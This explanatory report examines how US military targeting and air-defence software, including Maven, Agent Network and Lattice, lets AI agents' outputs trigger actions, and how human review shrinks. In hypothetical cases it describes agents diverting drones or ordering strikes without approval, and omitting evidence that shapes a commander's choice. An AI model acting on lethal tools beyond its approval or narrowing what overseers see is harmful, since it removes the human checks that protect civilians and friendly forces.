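# Military software in which AI agents' outputs trigger actions with little human review

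## How a language model's output can become a military action

Armed forces use software to help decide what to attack, when and with which weapon. The United States military is now adding AI agents to that software. An agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, inside a program that lets it plan steps towards a goal, send commands to other software and act on the results. In June 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon) launched Agent Network, a set of agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

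Targeting software is already used on a large scale. Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that its Maven Smart System and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. That figure covers the software as a whole, so it can't be used to work out how many of those strikes involved a language model.

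### Command and control, and the targeting cycle

Command and control is the authority a commander holds over assigned forces, together with the people, equipment and procedures used to exercise it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates command, which sets the intent and the starting conditions, from control, which adjusts those conditions as events unfold. It also describes any command and control organisation by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. An AI agent can change all of these without anyone ordering a reorganisation. For example, an agent that chooses which databases to search also determines much of what the commander will know.

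Targeting is one part of this work, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes how American staffs do it. In deliberate targeting, they place targets on an air tasking order, a schedule that normally covers 24 hours of operations and takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for the schedule, and staff may have to finish it in minutes. Its six steps are find (detect something), fix (confirm what and where it is), track (keep it in view), target (choose a weapon and obtain approval), engage (give the order) and assess (check the result). This sequence, informally called the kill chain, is part of the stage of the larger joint targeting cycle in which forces carry out missions. The larger cycle starts from the commander's objectives. Staff then develop and rank targets, compare the weapons and forces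 that could deal with them, obtain the commander's decision, plan and carry out the missions, and assess the results.

Some attacks received only a short review even before language models existed. U.S. Air Force doctrine encourages commanders to run targeting steps in parallel when time is short. If the aircraft that spots a target can also attack it, the crew may complete the "target" and "engage" steps without a lengthy approval process. The Air Force accepts that this speed adds risk, because it leaves less time to coordinate and to keep friendly forces from interfering with each other.

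### From a chatbot that answers to an agent that acts

Chatbots and agents both use a model that produces text. If an analyst asks a chatbot where an enemy brigade will move next and the answer is wrong, the error has no effect until the analyst acts on it. In an agent, a program around the model picks out text in an agreed format and runs it as a command, known as a tool call. A tool call might query a database, point a drone's camera or send a message to a weapon system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a working definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions.

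Palantir, the company behind Maven, publishes manuals for its general platform that show how the parts fit together, though they do not settle how the military has configured Maven. One pass through an agent's loop goes roughly like this:

1. Trigger. A person types a request, or an event starts the agent with nobody asking. In Palantir's *AIP Logic integration with Automate*, the example is an automation that monitors a set of records and starts the model whenever a new one appears.
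2. Retrieval of data. The program fetches material for the model to read. The developer decides which kinds of record are within reach, using the object query tool that Palantir's *Tools* describes.
3. Plan. The model breaks the goal into smaller ones. The ethics researcher Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, imagines an agent with the order to maintain air superiority over a sector. It might set itself sub-goals for surveillance, threat identification and interception, then reorder them when a new radar track appears.
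4. Tool call. The model writes a command. Some of Palantir's models can issue several at once.
5. Permission check. Ordinary code compares the command with what this agent may do, then blocks it, passes it or holds it for a person.
6. Approval step. If the settings require one, the command waits until somebody accepts, changes or rejects it. Palantir's reviewers see a preview of the proposed action, the reason for it and a log of how the model arrived at it.
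7. Execution. The software carries out the command. In Palantir's case this happens automatically once the reviewer accepts.
8. Log. The software records the command and its result.
9. Next step. The result goes back to the model, which either stops or begins another pass. Each output feeds the next input, so, as Richard and colleagues point out, variation builds up along the chain and two runs from the same starting point can end far apart.

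The execution step can be a routine database edit. In Palantir's platform, an "action" typically edits a shared database of the things an organisation deals with, such as vehicles, units or sites. Other software may read the same database. If a weapon crew's display shows orders based on a status field, changing that field from "candidate" to "approved" orders the crew to fire.

### A missile launcher, from image to strike order

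The following case is invented, but its checks follow the Air Force's doctrine.

A satellite image shows a long vehicle under trees at the edge of a valley. An image-recognition program, which need not be a language model, labels it a probable mobile missile launcher and creates a record. That completes the find step, and the new record triggers the agent. *Point 1: an analyst can open the image and reject the label.*

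The agent retrieves a week of earlier images, some radio intercepts and the known positions of enemy units. The valley was empty yesterday, and one intercept mentions a fuel delivery nearby. *Point 2: an analyst can look at what the agent retrieved and add what it missed, say a report of decoys in the area.*

One image is too little to fix the target, so the model writes a tool call that diverts a drone to the valley. Under the doctrine the air commander may have to decide whether a diversion is worth it, though operations staff can often do so themselves. *Point 3: an officer can refuse to release the drone.*

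The drone finds the vehicle and follows it into a village, where it disappears behind a warehouse. Six minutes later a similar vehicle drives out. Doctrine allows for this: staff who lose the track may have to fix the target again, or even find it again. An agent might do that, or it might record the two vehicles as one. *Point 4: the drone's camera operator can say that it is a different truck.*

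In the target step, the agent calls other programs to list the weapons in range, estimate the damage to nearby buildings and check the no-strike list. It then writes three courses of action, each specifying forces, timing and expected results: an aircraft in eleven minutes, a rocket battery in four, or continued surveillance. *Point 5: a targeting specialist or military lawyer can check the inputs, including whether the population data for the village is out of date.* *Point 6: the officer with authority to engage can choose an option, change it or reject them all.* The air commander may hold that authority or delegate it to the chief of combat operations. For certain sensitive targets, it is held by someone senior to the commander of the whole joint force.

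The officer picks the rocket battery, and the software sends the order. Doctrine calls for staff to confirm in this step that the target is hostile, and for the weapon's operator to receive and understand the order. *Point 7: the crew can query it, or report that friendly troops have moved into the area.*

After the strike, the drone films the site, and the agent either enters the launcher as destroyed or proposes a second strike. *An analyst can watch the footage before anyone relies on that entry (point 8).* If nobody does and the entry is wrong, the agent will retrieve the error the next time it analyzes the valley.

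If an armed force removed every human step except the officer's choice among the three options, it could still truthfully say that a human approved the strike. Davidovic argues that this approval would mean little. She compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because the police left out a video that proved an alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the omission explains the charge. Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents, and her argument is philosophical rather than a test of a system. The argument also depends on the rest of the chain. A camera operator who says "wrong truck" gives the officer a fact that the agent did not select. Without the operator, the lawyer and the analyst, the comparison with the prosecutor is hard to reject.

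### Four ways to divide the work

The same launcher agent could run under four arrangements. The quickest way to tell them apart is by what happens if the officer does nothing.

| Arrangement | What the agent does about the launcher | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The model informs | Reports a probable launcher and its position; staff work out a response | No strike |
| The model proposes and a person chooses | Presents three finished options and waits | No strike |
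| The model acts unless stopped | Announces a strike in sixty seconds and shows a cancel button | The strike goes ahead |
| The model acts alone | Sends the order and reports afterwards | The strike goes ahead, with no chance to cancel |

A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action before it happens, and a human on the loop if it acts unless a supervising person stops it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches these terms to two Pentagon categories, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised autonomous weapons, respectively. A third category, autonomous weapons, covers those that select and engage targets without further intervention after someone activates them. The Pentagon wrote these definitions for weapons, and Just Security finds it unclear how they apply to an agent that only draws up courses of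 action for a commander.

Human review can be set separately for each tool call, so one system can mix several arrangements. In the launcher case, the agent might search databases without review, divert the drone unless an officer objects, and wait for approval before a rocket strike. The label "human in the loop" would fit the rocket strike but not the whole system, because the agent could divert the drone without anyone's approval.

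Moving from one arrangement to another does not require a better model. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. They describe one imaginary agent at different levels of autonomy, keeping its model, tools, environment and task the same. The user's role ranges from operator, who does the planning, to observer. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. This distinction matters for weapons because an agent with no tool for sending fire orders cannot send them, however autonomously it runs.

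In commercial software, the change can be a single setting. Palantir lets developers set an agent's action tool to run automatically or only after the user confirms. If the launcher agent used such a tool for strike orders, it would propose strikes when the tool required confirmation and order them on its own when the tool ran automatically. Without the tool, it would only provide information. Neither changing the setting nor adding the sixty-second countdown would require a new model, though the countdown would take some extra programming. Palantir advises customers to hold consequential or ambiguous actions for review, and to automate only where the purpose, possible impact and means of recovery justify it. A military operator may well lack the authority to change the setting, but that limit comes from rules and access rights.

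Weapons makers have similar latitude. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", able to step in while the drone runs the mission. But in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive said the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage. By that account, the drone could operate with the operator only supervising, but users choose the stricter arrangement.

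How closely people review an agent's actions can change over time. The best figures on this come from civilian programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so many had moved from approving each step (in the loop) to watching and stepping in (on the loop). The switch takes one keyboard shortcut, according to Anthropic's manual. Anthropic also made a mode in which software screens commands in the user's place the default on several of its plans, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

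These percentages don't predict what would happen in a targeting cell, because programmers can undo most of their agents' mistakes, while a rocket can't be recalled. But the reason for the drift applies there too, since approving every step gets tiresome as the steps multiply. Keeping track of the settings may also be difficult. In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an unnamed defence intelligence security official described enthusiasm for letting people in the department build their own agents, but acknowledged that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge.

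Much of the public worry about military AI draws on simulations in which researchers let a language model decide for a country or an armed force, and its choice takes effect in the simulated world with no human approval. Real forces keep a staff around the model, at least on paper, so defenders of the new systems can fairly object that the simulations leave out the colonel, the lawyer and the rocket crew. This leaves open how little human review must remain before the simulations describe the real system.

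How much control a human reviewer has over a strike depends on the reviewer's time, information and advice, as well as on having an approval button. An officer with twenty minutes, the original imagery and a lawyer at the next desk can overrule the launcher agent for reasons the agent never supplied. If the same officer has fifteen seconds and a single screen that the agent filled in, the strike will depend almost entirely on what the model wrote, even though the officer must still approve it.

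## Targeting software: Palantir's Maven Smart System and the Pentagon's Agent Network

American forces can already do much of the work in the launcher case, from the first image to the damage report, with one product, Palantir's Maven Smart System. It puts intelligence feeds, possible targets and available weapons on one digital map, and users can order a strike from the same screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the system to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir stepped in soon afterwards.

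The US military uses Maven in every combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A deputy undersecretary of defence put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that wider licences for the Marine Corps took effect on October 1. Many of these users do no targeting, since the military also uses the platform to follow its own forces and share intelligence with allies.

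### From data feed to damage report

In 2024 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in its version of Maven. Data for a targeting decision can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Staff used to collect these from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it. Putting everything on one map is mostly data engineering, so some of the time Maven saves may have little to do with AI.

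Computer-vision models trained on labelled pictures of objects such as tanks and launchers then search the imagery. For each object it detects, a model returns a label and a position, which Maven shows as a yellow box on the image. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.

The software's early history shows why people need to check its output. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about the project, describes the software's first deployment, in Somalia. It judged each frame of video separately, so its detections flickered on and off, and it picked up so many objects that analysts quickly stopped using it. After more work on the settings, it found a person hiding in bushes whom no human had spotted. Later, soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps noticed that detection got worse as the weather changed, and worked with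 the developers to improve it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) recounts that episode as part of a study of how the corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

In those exercises, staff narrowed the detections to targets they could lawfully attack, ranked them by priority and assigned them to firing units. Maven sent each request to the people in the chain of command who had to approve it.

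A recommendation algorithm proposes aircraft, artillery or other assets for a strike and ranks them. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares the candidates by time to strike, distance and fuel. Ordinary software can produce such a ranking without a language model by dropping every asset that cannot reach the target and scoring the rest with a formula. The formula still influences the choice. In the launcher case, a score based only on time would put the rocket battery (four minutes) above the aircraft (eleven minutes), but a score that gave more weight to damage in the village might reverse the order.

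The user then orders the strike and watches its effects through the same feeds. Analysts examine the damage and can store their assessments in Maven, where other staff can find them.

| Stage | Main kind of software | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Data integration | Decides which sources to connect |
| Detection | Computer vision | Reviews the boxes and labels |
| Target approval | Workflow software that routes requests | Checks the target and approves or rejects it |
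| Choice of weapon | Ranking algorithm | Compares the candidates and picks one |
| Strike order | Messaging between systems | Sends the order |
| Damage assessment | Video feeds and a database | Judges the result |
| Questions, summaries and draft plans | Language models | Asks, reads and decides what to use |

By Manson's count, humans were present at six points in the version of the decision loop that Maven's developers used. With Maven, computers replaced them at three of those points and a person became a supervisor at a fourth. The commander still made the final decision to strike. Her count is based on reporting from 2023 and 2024, when Maven relied mainly on computer vision and workflow software, so human involvement had already shrunk before language models had much of a role.

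### What the language models can read and change

A computer-vision model can detect a launcher in a valley. A language model might analyze a month of such reports and find that launchers arrive there a day after fuel deliveries. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can find patterns across time in thousands of detections, and can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action.

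Palantir provides these models through a software layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS describes three of the platform's tools in Maven, based on non-public Palantir documentation.

The most limited tool is Maven Threads, which lets users analyse documents they upload. An officer might use it to find every mention of a particular valley in a stack of reports. The tool's description covers reading and analysis but not changing target records.

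Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that have access to an organisation's own information and to tools. Its commercial counterpart appears to be the product described in Palantir's *AIP Chatbot Studio*, which supports "read and write workflows". Developers there can give an assistant six kinds of tool, which let it read records through object queries, edit them through actions, ask its user to clarify a request, update a variable in an application (for example, to change which group of vehicles is displayed), run a function, or send a command that starts an operation in another Palantir application. With the command tool, what the assistant can do depends on what the other application can do, so someone who checked only the assistant's permission to edit records could miss some of its capabilities.

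Maven Logic lets users build, test and release functions that use a language model, without writing code. A function might read an intercept and return the place names in it. What a function can change depends on where a developer connects it. In Palantir's commercial product, an assistant that calls a published function automatically gets the latest version unless its developer specifies an older one. An assistant's behaviour could therefore change after an officer has approved it, without anyone editing the assistant itself, because a colleague has improved a function it calls.

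Editing tools can require confirmation. In manual mode, the agent fills in the details of the change and then asks the user to confirm, according to a reply to AryanThadani02 in *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?*, a question on Palantir's user forum. In the launcher case, the officer would see a form with the target type, position and status already entered. Checking a completed form is quicker than filling one in, but it doesn't require the officer to work out any of the answers.

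Many of the people who set these options will be soldiers. The U.S. Army's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* describes a course that should enable graduates to build applications and AI agents in Maven for their units or commanders. A unit that builds its own agent knows which questions its commander asks, which a contractor might not, but it may know much less about what happens when a function the agent uses changes.

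Anthropic's Claude originally powered Maven's language features, but after a contract dispute with the company, the Pentagon moved its Maven work to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said in September that the switch had happened months earlier. He added that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. These impressions of convenience and speed don't show which model makes fewer mistakes about targets.

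Reports from the war with Iran suggest that language models work close to the approval step. Maven with Claude sifted classified data, suggested hundreds of targets and gave their precise locations, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. The account doesn't separate the roles of the two products, so the locations may well have come from computer vision or other sensors. In an interview preserved by Stealth Edit Watch, a website that tracks edits to news pages, an unidentified speaker said Claude could help with everything short of signing off on a target, including pairing weapons with targets. The sourcing is thin, but if the claim is right, the language model also takes part in a job that CSIS assigns to the ranking algorithm.

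### What the speed figures measure

The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from Probasco, who wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell, with roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people regard the older cell as the most efficient in American military history. Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon staff and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one development exercise.

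This is useful evidence of what experienced users believed, but it is far from a controlled comparison. The study reports no common measure, such as correct targets per hour, on which the two cells performed equally. One cell fought a war, while the other took part in exercises ranging from simulations to live fire at practice targets. The version of Maven in the study combined sensor data, computer vision and workflow support, so we can learn little about language models from the hundredfold reduction in staff.

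Army leaders hoped to go further, with firing units making 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 people did all of that work, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's time, including every check by an analyst or lawyer.

The figure for language models has even less support. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that they increase targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, which would make a fiftyfold gain overall. A summary of her book by AI Directory gives a rise from under 100 targets a day to about 5,000 in some cases, also roughly fiftyfold. Both figures may come from the same estimate, in which case the second does not confirm the first.

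The effect on human review also depends on what "speed" refers to. Suppose a target takes 60 minutes, with 40 to gather and summarise information and 20 for people to review it. If a language model makes the first part five times faster, the total falls to 28 minutes, so the whole process is a little over twice as fast. Making the whole process five times faster would mean finishing in 12 minutes, which would require a shorter review even if gathering took no time. Staff could instead work on more targets at once, but if the same number of reviewers handled five times as many, each target would get a fifth of the attention.

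Official statements do not make clear how long anyone spent checking a target. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that Maven and its companion data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley also credited them with cutting the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. Both claims can be true if the first covers a single step, such as finding a record, and the second covers coordination among many staffs.

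CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment, because software does the first pass and people stay responsible for reviewing the labels, which it says Maven makes quick and easy. Manson told Hendrix that to find out, the military would have to disclose how long it takes over each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. Maven might make that disclosure easier, because it tags every piece of data and staff can trace a decision afterwards.

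### Agent Network: when the software starts the inquiry

So far, a person has usually started the work by opening an image or asking an assistant a question. Agent Network's agents instead scan continuously and bring options to commanders without being asked. Palantir supplies the command and control software that Maven is built on. The other named contractor is Lumbra, a newer company whose software coordinates AI agents and already runs on government systems. Stanley's office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands.

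MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, lists the intended uses as operational planning, predictive targeting and decision workflows, all with "human-supervised" agents. That phrase could mean that a human must approve each action, or only that a human monitors the agents and can intervene. The official statement that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets is firmer, but it describes a narrower role than the Pentagon's January strategy might suggest. That strategy included executing the kill chain in the project's purpose, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Both descriptions can be accurate if the agents prepare each step and a commander approves the strike.

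The Department of War seems to use "select" in a sense that covers a commander picking one of three targets that agents chose. If an agent fails to mention a valley, nobody has a reason to look there, whereas an analyst who asks about the valley and gets a poor answer at least knows that somebody asked.

How far people should trust a detection also depends on whether software started the inquiry, even if the software is equally accurate either way. For example, a hypothetical agent might catch 90 percent of missile launchers and wrongly flag one in 500 other vehicles.

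- An analyst has an intercept that points to a valley with ten vehicles, one of them a launcher, and asks the agent to check them. On average it will flag 0.9 launchers and 0.018 other vehicles. A flagged vehicle is a launcher about 98 percent of the time.
- The same agent scans 50,000 vehicles across the whole region without being asked, and 20 of them are launchers. It flags 18 launchers and about 100 other vehicles. Now a flagged vehicle is a launcher only about 15 percent of the time.

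The analyst's reason for asking had already ruled out most false alarms. A good agent could recover some of that advantage by comparing several sources before raising an alert, but the sources would have to fail independently, and two reports based on the same mistaken image do not.

Analysts who start their own inquiries can stop when they have as many as they can handle, but a continuous scan produces options at whatever rate the data and the alert threshold allow. If staff cannot keep up, they can raise the threshold and miss more real targets, add reviewers, or review each option less carefully. Even if Agent Network produces options within seconds, as promised, people cannot read them any faster.

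The case for continuous scanning is that people often never look at the imagery. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones recorded around the clock and no one reviewed the footage. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. An agent that misses some launchers may still find more than a staff that never opens the files. That is a good reason to let agents suggest where people should look, but a weaker one for having them attach finished strike options to what they find, because agents that do this have also chosen the evidence and the alternatives.

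As of early December 2026, no public report appears to describe a unit using Agent Network in an operation. The June announcement mentions testing "throughout development and fielding", which leaves it unclear how much of Agent Network was working at launch. News coverage since then has mostly been about Maven, whose users already have tools for building agents. Stanley told Congress in May that his office was developing a separate "agentic warfighting" project with European Command.

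The number of agents deployed is a poor guide to what is in use. Stanley reported that the department had deployed more than 60,000 agents through GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, but in September an official with access to the platform told Vincent that they could not build agents on it.

The official quoted earlier on the difficulty of tracking agents also thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. The official has no direct role in Agent Network, but the project will run alongside agents that many offices are building, and one agent's output can become another's input.

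### From approval to the aircraft

Once a person approves a target, other people normally still have to turn that approval into an attack. In May 2026, Palantir representatives told the defence publication Janes about a much shorter process. Rozouvan reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of the platform behind Maven can connect sensor to weapon once an operator has approved the target. In one example, the platform sent a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer over Link 16, a data link NATO forces use to exchange tactical information. The pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile.

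Suppose the officer in the launcher case had chosen the aircraft. In a more traditional arrangement, staff would write up the order and a controller would pass it on, often by voice. The crew would enter the coordinates, read them back, check the description against what they could see, and release the weapon. In Palantir's example, the message replaces the written order, the relay and the manual entry of coordinates. The two remaining human acts are approving the strike and releasing the weapon. The pilot can still refuse, and might look at the target through the aircraft's own sensors, but the procedure described to Janes does not require the pilot to look.

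Some of the lost steps caused errors. Manson told Hendrix about a 2001 strike in Afghanistan in which the battery ran out in the device American troops were using to call it in. When the device restarted, it replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans. A direct link would prevent mistakes in typing or hearing a coordinate, but it would deliver a wrong coordinate from the database as reliably as a correct one. No controller or crew member would read the coordinate aloud, when they might notice that it matched a friendly position.

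The link can work without a language model. It matters for agents if an agent prepared the target that the officer approved, because any error in the agent's work would then reach the cockpit after only one person had reviewed it. If the weapon had no crew, the officer would also be the last person able to stop the attack.

The evidence for this arrangement comes mainly from its vendor, Palantir. The company's representatives spoke of an automated strike "that works", but this does not show that an air force uses the procedure in combat. Rozouvan also reported trials in which a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. A soldier who can see the target might judge it better than an officer at a distant headquarters, but a phone screen can show little of the other evidence.

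European forces have some experience with this software. CSIS counts NATO allies among Maven's users, and alliance members took part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. European Command has built its own command and control system on Maven, but it is an American headquarters, so this is weak evidence of what European armies have adopted. Palantir representatives indicated to Rozouvan that some European militaries are further along than others in connecting sensors to weapons automatically and carrying out strikes. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence business in Britain, said a human remains in the loop and that the system can adapt to how far each military "wants to automate targeting", within the law.

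## Air defence and battle management: Anduril's Lattice and the Air Force trials

The officer in the launcher case had minutes to choose among three options, but the defenders of an air base may have less than one minute to identify and shoot down a drone three kilometres away. Air defence crews therefore depend on software to sort radar contacts and suggest shots. Anduril's Lattice, one of the main American products, links sensors, weapons and command posts from many manufacturers.

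### How Lattice handles an approaching drone

Anduril's pages for outside developers and Davidovic's summary of the company's marketing outline the process fairly clearly. Suppose a small drone approaches a base at night.

1. Fuse. A radar reports an object, a camera picks up a dark shape in the same direction, and a radio receiver detects a control signal. Lattice converts the reports to a common format and combines them into one track. If it wrongly combines two drones, the operator sees one threat instead of two.
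2. Classify. Machine-learning software labels the track as, say, a drone, a bird or a light aircraft.
3. Prioritise. Lattice picks out the information that most needs attention. In air defence, the order might depend on how soon each object could reach the base.
4. Look again. If the data are poor, Lattice can recommend sending one of the base's own drones for a closer look.
5. Choose an effector, meaning anything that acts on a target, such as an interceptor or a jammer. Lattice alerts the operator and presents options for dealing with the intruder, according to Janes.
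6. Pass the order. The choice becomes a task, a structured message with an objective and parameters. According to Anduril's *Tasks overview*, Lattice marks a new task as sent, and the recipient carries it out and reports success or failure.

Anduril calls the recipient of a task a "taskable agent". It can be a person, vehicle, group or piece of software, so the term does not imply a language model. The sender can also be software. Each task must record which operator or connected program created it, but none of the five required fields names a person who approved it. A force that wants an approval step must add it elsewhere, such as on the screen where an operator creates the task or in the weapon that receives it.

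### Counter-drone defence, Guam and the Army's new command system

Lattice is furthest along in defence against small drones. The Army chose it as the fire control platform for IBCS-M, a mobile system that should let one operator deal with several threats at once, according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program*. The Pentagon's joint counter-drone task force also chose Lattice for command and control, according to Anduril's *JIATF-401 selects Lattice as enterprise tactical command and control platform for C-UAS* (2026).

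Anduril says IBCS-M "automates fire control". This could mean that the software calculates where to aim and leaves the firing to the operator, or that it also fires the weapon. Anduril reported four kills in four live-fire intercepts during a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The result is encouraging, but a system that hit only half its targets would get four in a row about one time in 16.

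Anduril's Guam Battle Manager is a prototype for defending Guam, an American island in the western Pacific, against missiles. The island's missile defence systems belong to several military services, and operators have had to combine their information by hand. The software shows the tracks, the state of each weapon and the remaining interceptors on one display. It also assigns sensors automatically and keeps updating a schedule of what each system could do next, according to COTS Journal's *Anduril to Deliver Battle Management Solution for Missile Defense*. But it only recommends shots, according to Defence Connect's *Anduril demonstrates AI-powered Battle Manager during Valiant Shield 2026*.

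Anduril showed the prototype at Valiant Shield, a large Pacific exercise, less than six months after winning the contract. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command used synthetic threats in the exercise's Guam scenario, so the demonstration is better evidence that the systems can connect than that their recommendations would hold up against an enemy trying to confuse the sensors. The Army is also looking at rival software from Lockheed Martin. In an August demonstration, it tracked hundreds of objects and chose shots with an algorithm "informed by thousands of simulations" (Lockheed Martin, 2026).

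Lattice may have its widest effect through Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's project to connect a division's vehicles, sensors and headquarters. In June the Army put Anduril in charge of the project's common data layer, with Palantir and a smaller software company, Raft, as partners, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reports that two divisions are adopting it and that Lattice will be the command backbone for both.

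Anduril (2026) describes an exercise in which a special operations unit identified a target, Lattice generated courses of action and a commander picked one. Lattice then passed the target to a Marine Corps rocket unit without anyone having to retype anything. Anduril says targeting took minutes instead of hours. In another phase, the Army cut satellite and commercial communications and severed a unit's link to higher headquarters. The division still completed an electronic warfare and fires sequence over local connections. Soldiers need that resilience, but it also means an attack can go ahead when nobody can reach the lawyer or the senior officer at headquarters.

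### Language models in and around Lattice

As of April 2026, Davidovic knew of no public evidence that a language-model agent is central to Lattice. Public accounts of the Guam demonstration and the Army's June decision do not appear to change this, since they mention AI and autonomous recommendations, neither of which requires a language model. Anduril has a partnership with OpenAI to combine OpenAI's models with Lattice for defence against aerial attack, as UAS Magazine reported. That is a statement of intent, and it does not establish what the models would do or whether any version in service uses them.

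A language model could also influence Lattice from outside. Anduril lets other developers' programs read tracks from Lattice, feed data into it and create tasks, so an agent with that access could send an order through an ordinary tool call. Soldiers in an exercise with the 25th Infantry Division have already used Lattice alongside Raft's AI Mission System, a platform that includes language models, according to Lockheed Martin's *Surging Ahead with Speed to Meet Next Generation Command and Control*. In that account, Raft's software shared data and did not assign weapons. But Lattice could pass on a language model's error without containing a language model, so anyone investigating a mistaken shot would have to find out which program created the task and where its information came from.

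### Fixed rules and open-ended reasoning

Automatic air defence is decades older than language models. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without further orders once its crew has switched it to automatic. Such software compares a few measurements, like speed, heading and distance, with limits that people set in advance. The comparison takes a fraction of a second, and the same measurements always produce the same result. Engineers can run the software on thousands of recorded flights and list every one it would have fired at.

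Many newer systems add a trained classifier. Its mistakes are harder to predict, but it still chooses from a short list of labels. A language model can take in almost any kind of evidence. Suppose an aircraft has left its planned route and does not answer radio calls. A fixed rule might count both facts as suspicious. A language model could connect them with a message from an hour earlier about an electrical fault, and suggest that the crew needs help. It could also invent a connection, or change its answer when somebody rewords the message. Testers cannot list everything it might encounter, so its record on past cases is a weaker guide to how it will handle the next one.

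This flexibility is rarely worth the loss of predictability in the last seconds before an impact. Language models are more useful in planning, where staff have minutes and must combine orders, weapons data and reports. The Air Force has been testing AI tools for that work.

### The DASH trials

The Air Force began its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, in April 2025. In each trial, software teams have about two weeks in Las Vegas to build tools for one kind of decision. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during combat, then work through simulated fights with and without the tools. The trials follow an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*.

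| Trial | Decision | People alone | Software, or people using it | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What to do about a target or other object | Baseline | Seven times as fast | Similar for people and machines |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Officially similar; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | A full course of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 48% of people's options viable; 97% for the best tool |
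| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in the same time | No published figures |

The results of the first trial come from Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

The second trial tested tools for matching weapons to targets. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, a captain explained that a single job might need weapons on two aircraft, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link. Six companies, which the Air Force did not name, competed with a team of military programmers. Their tools gave the operator a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons.

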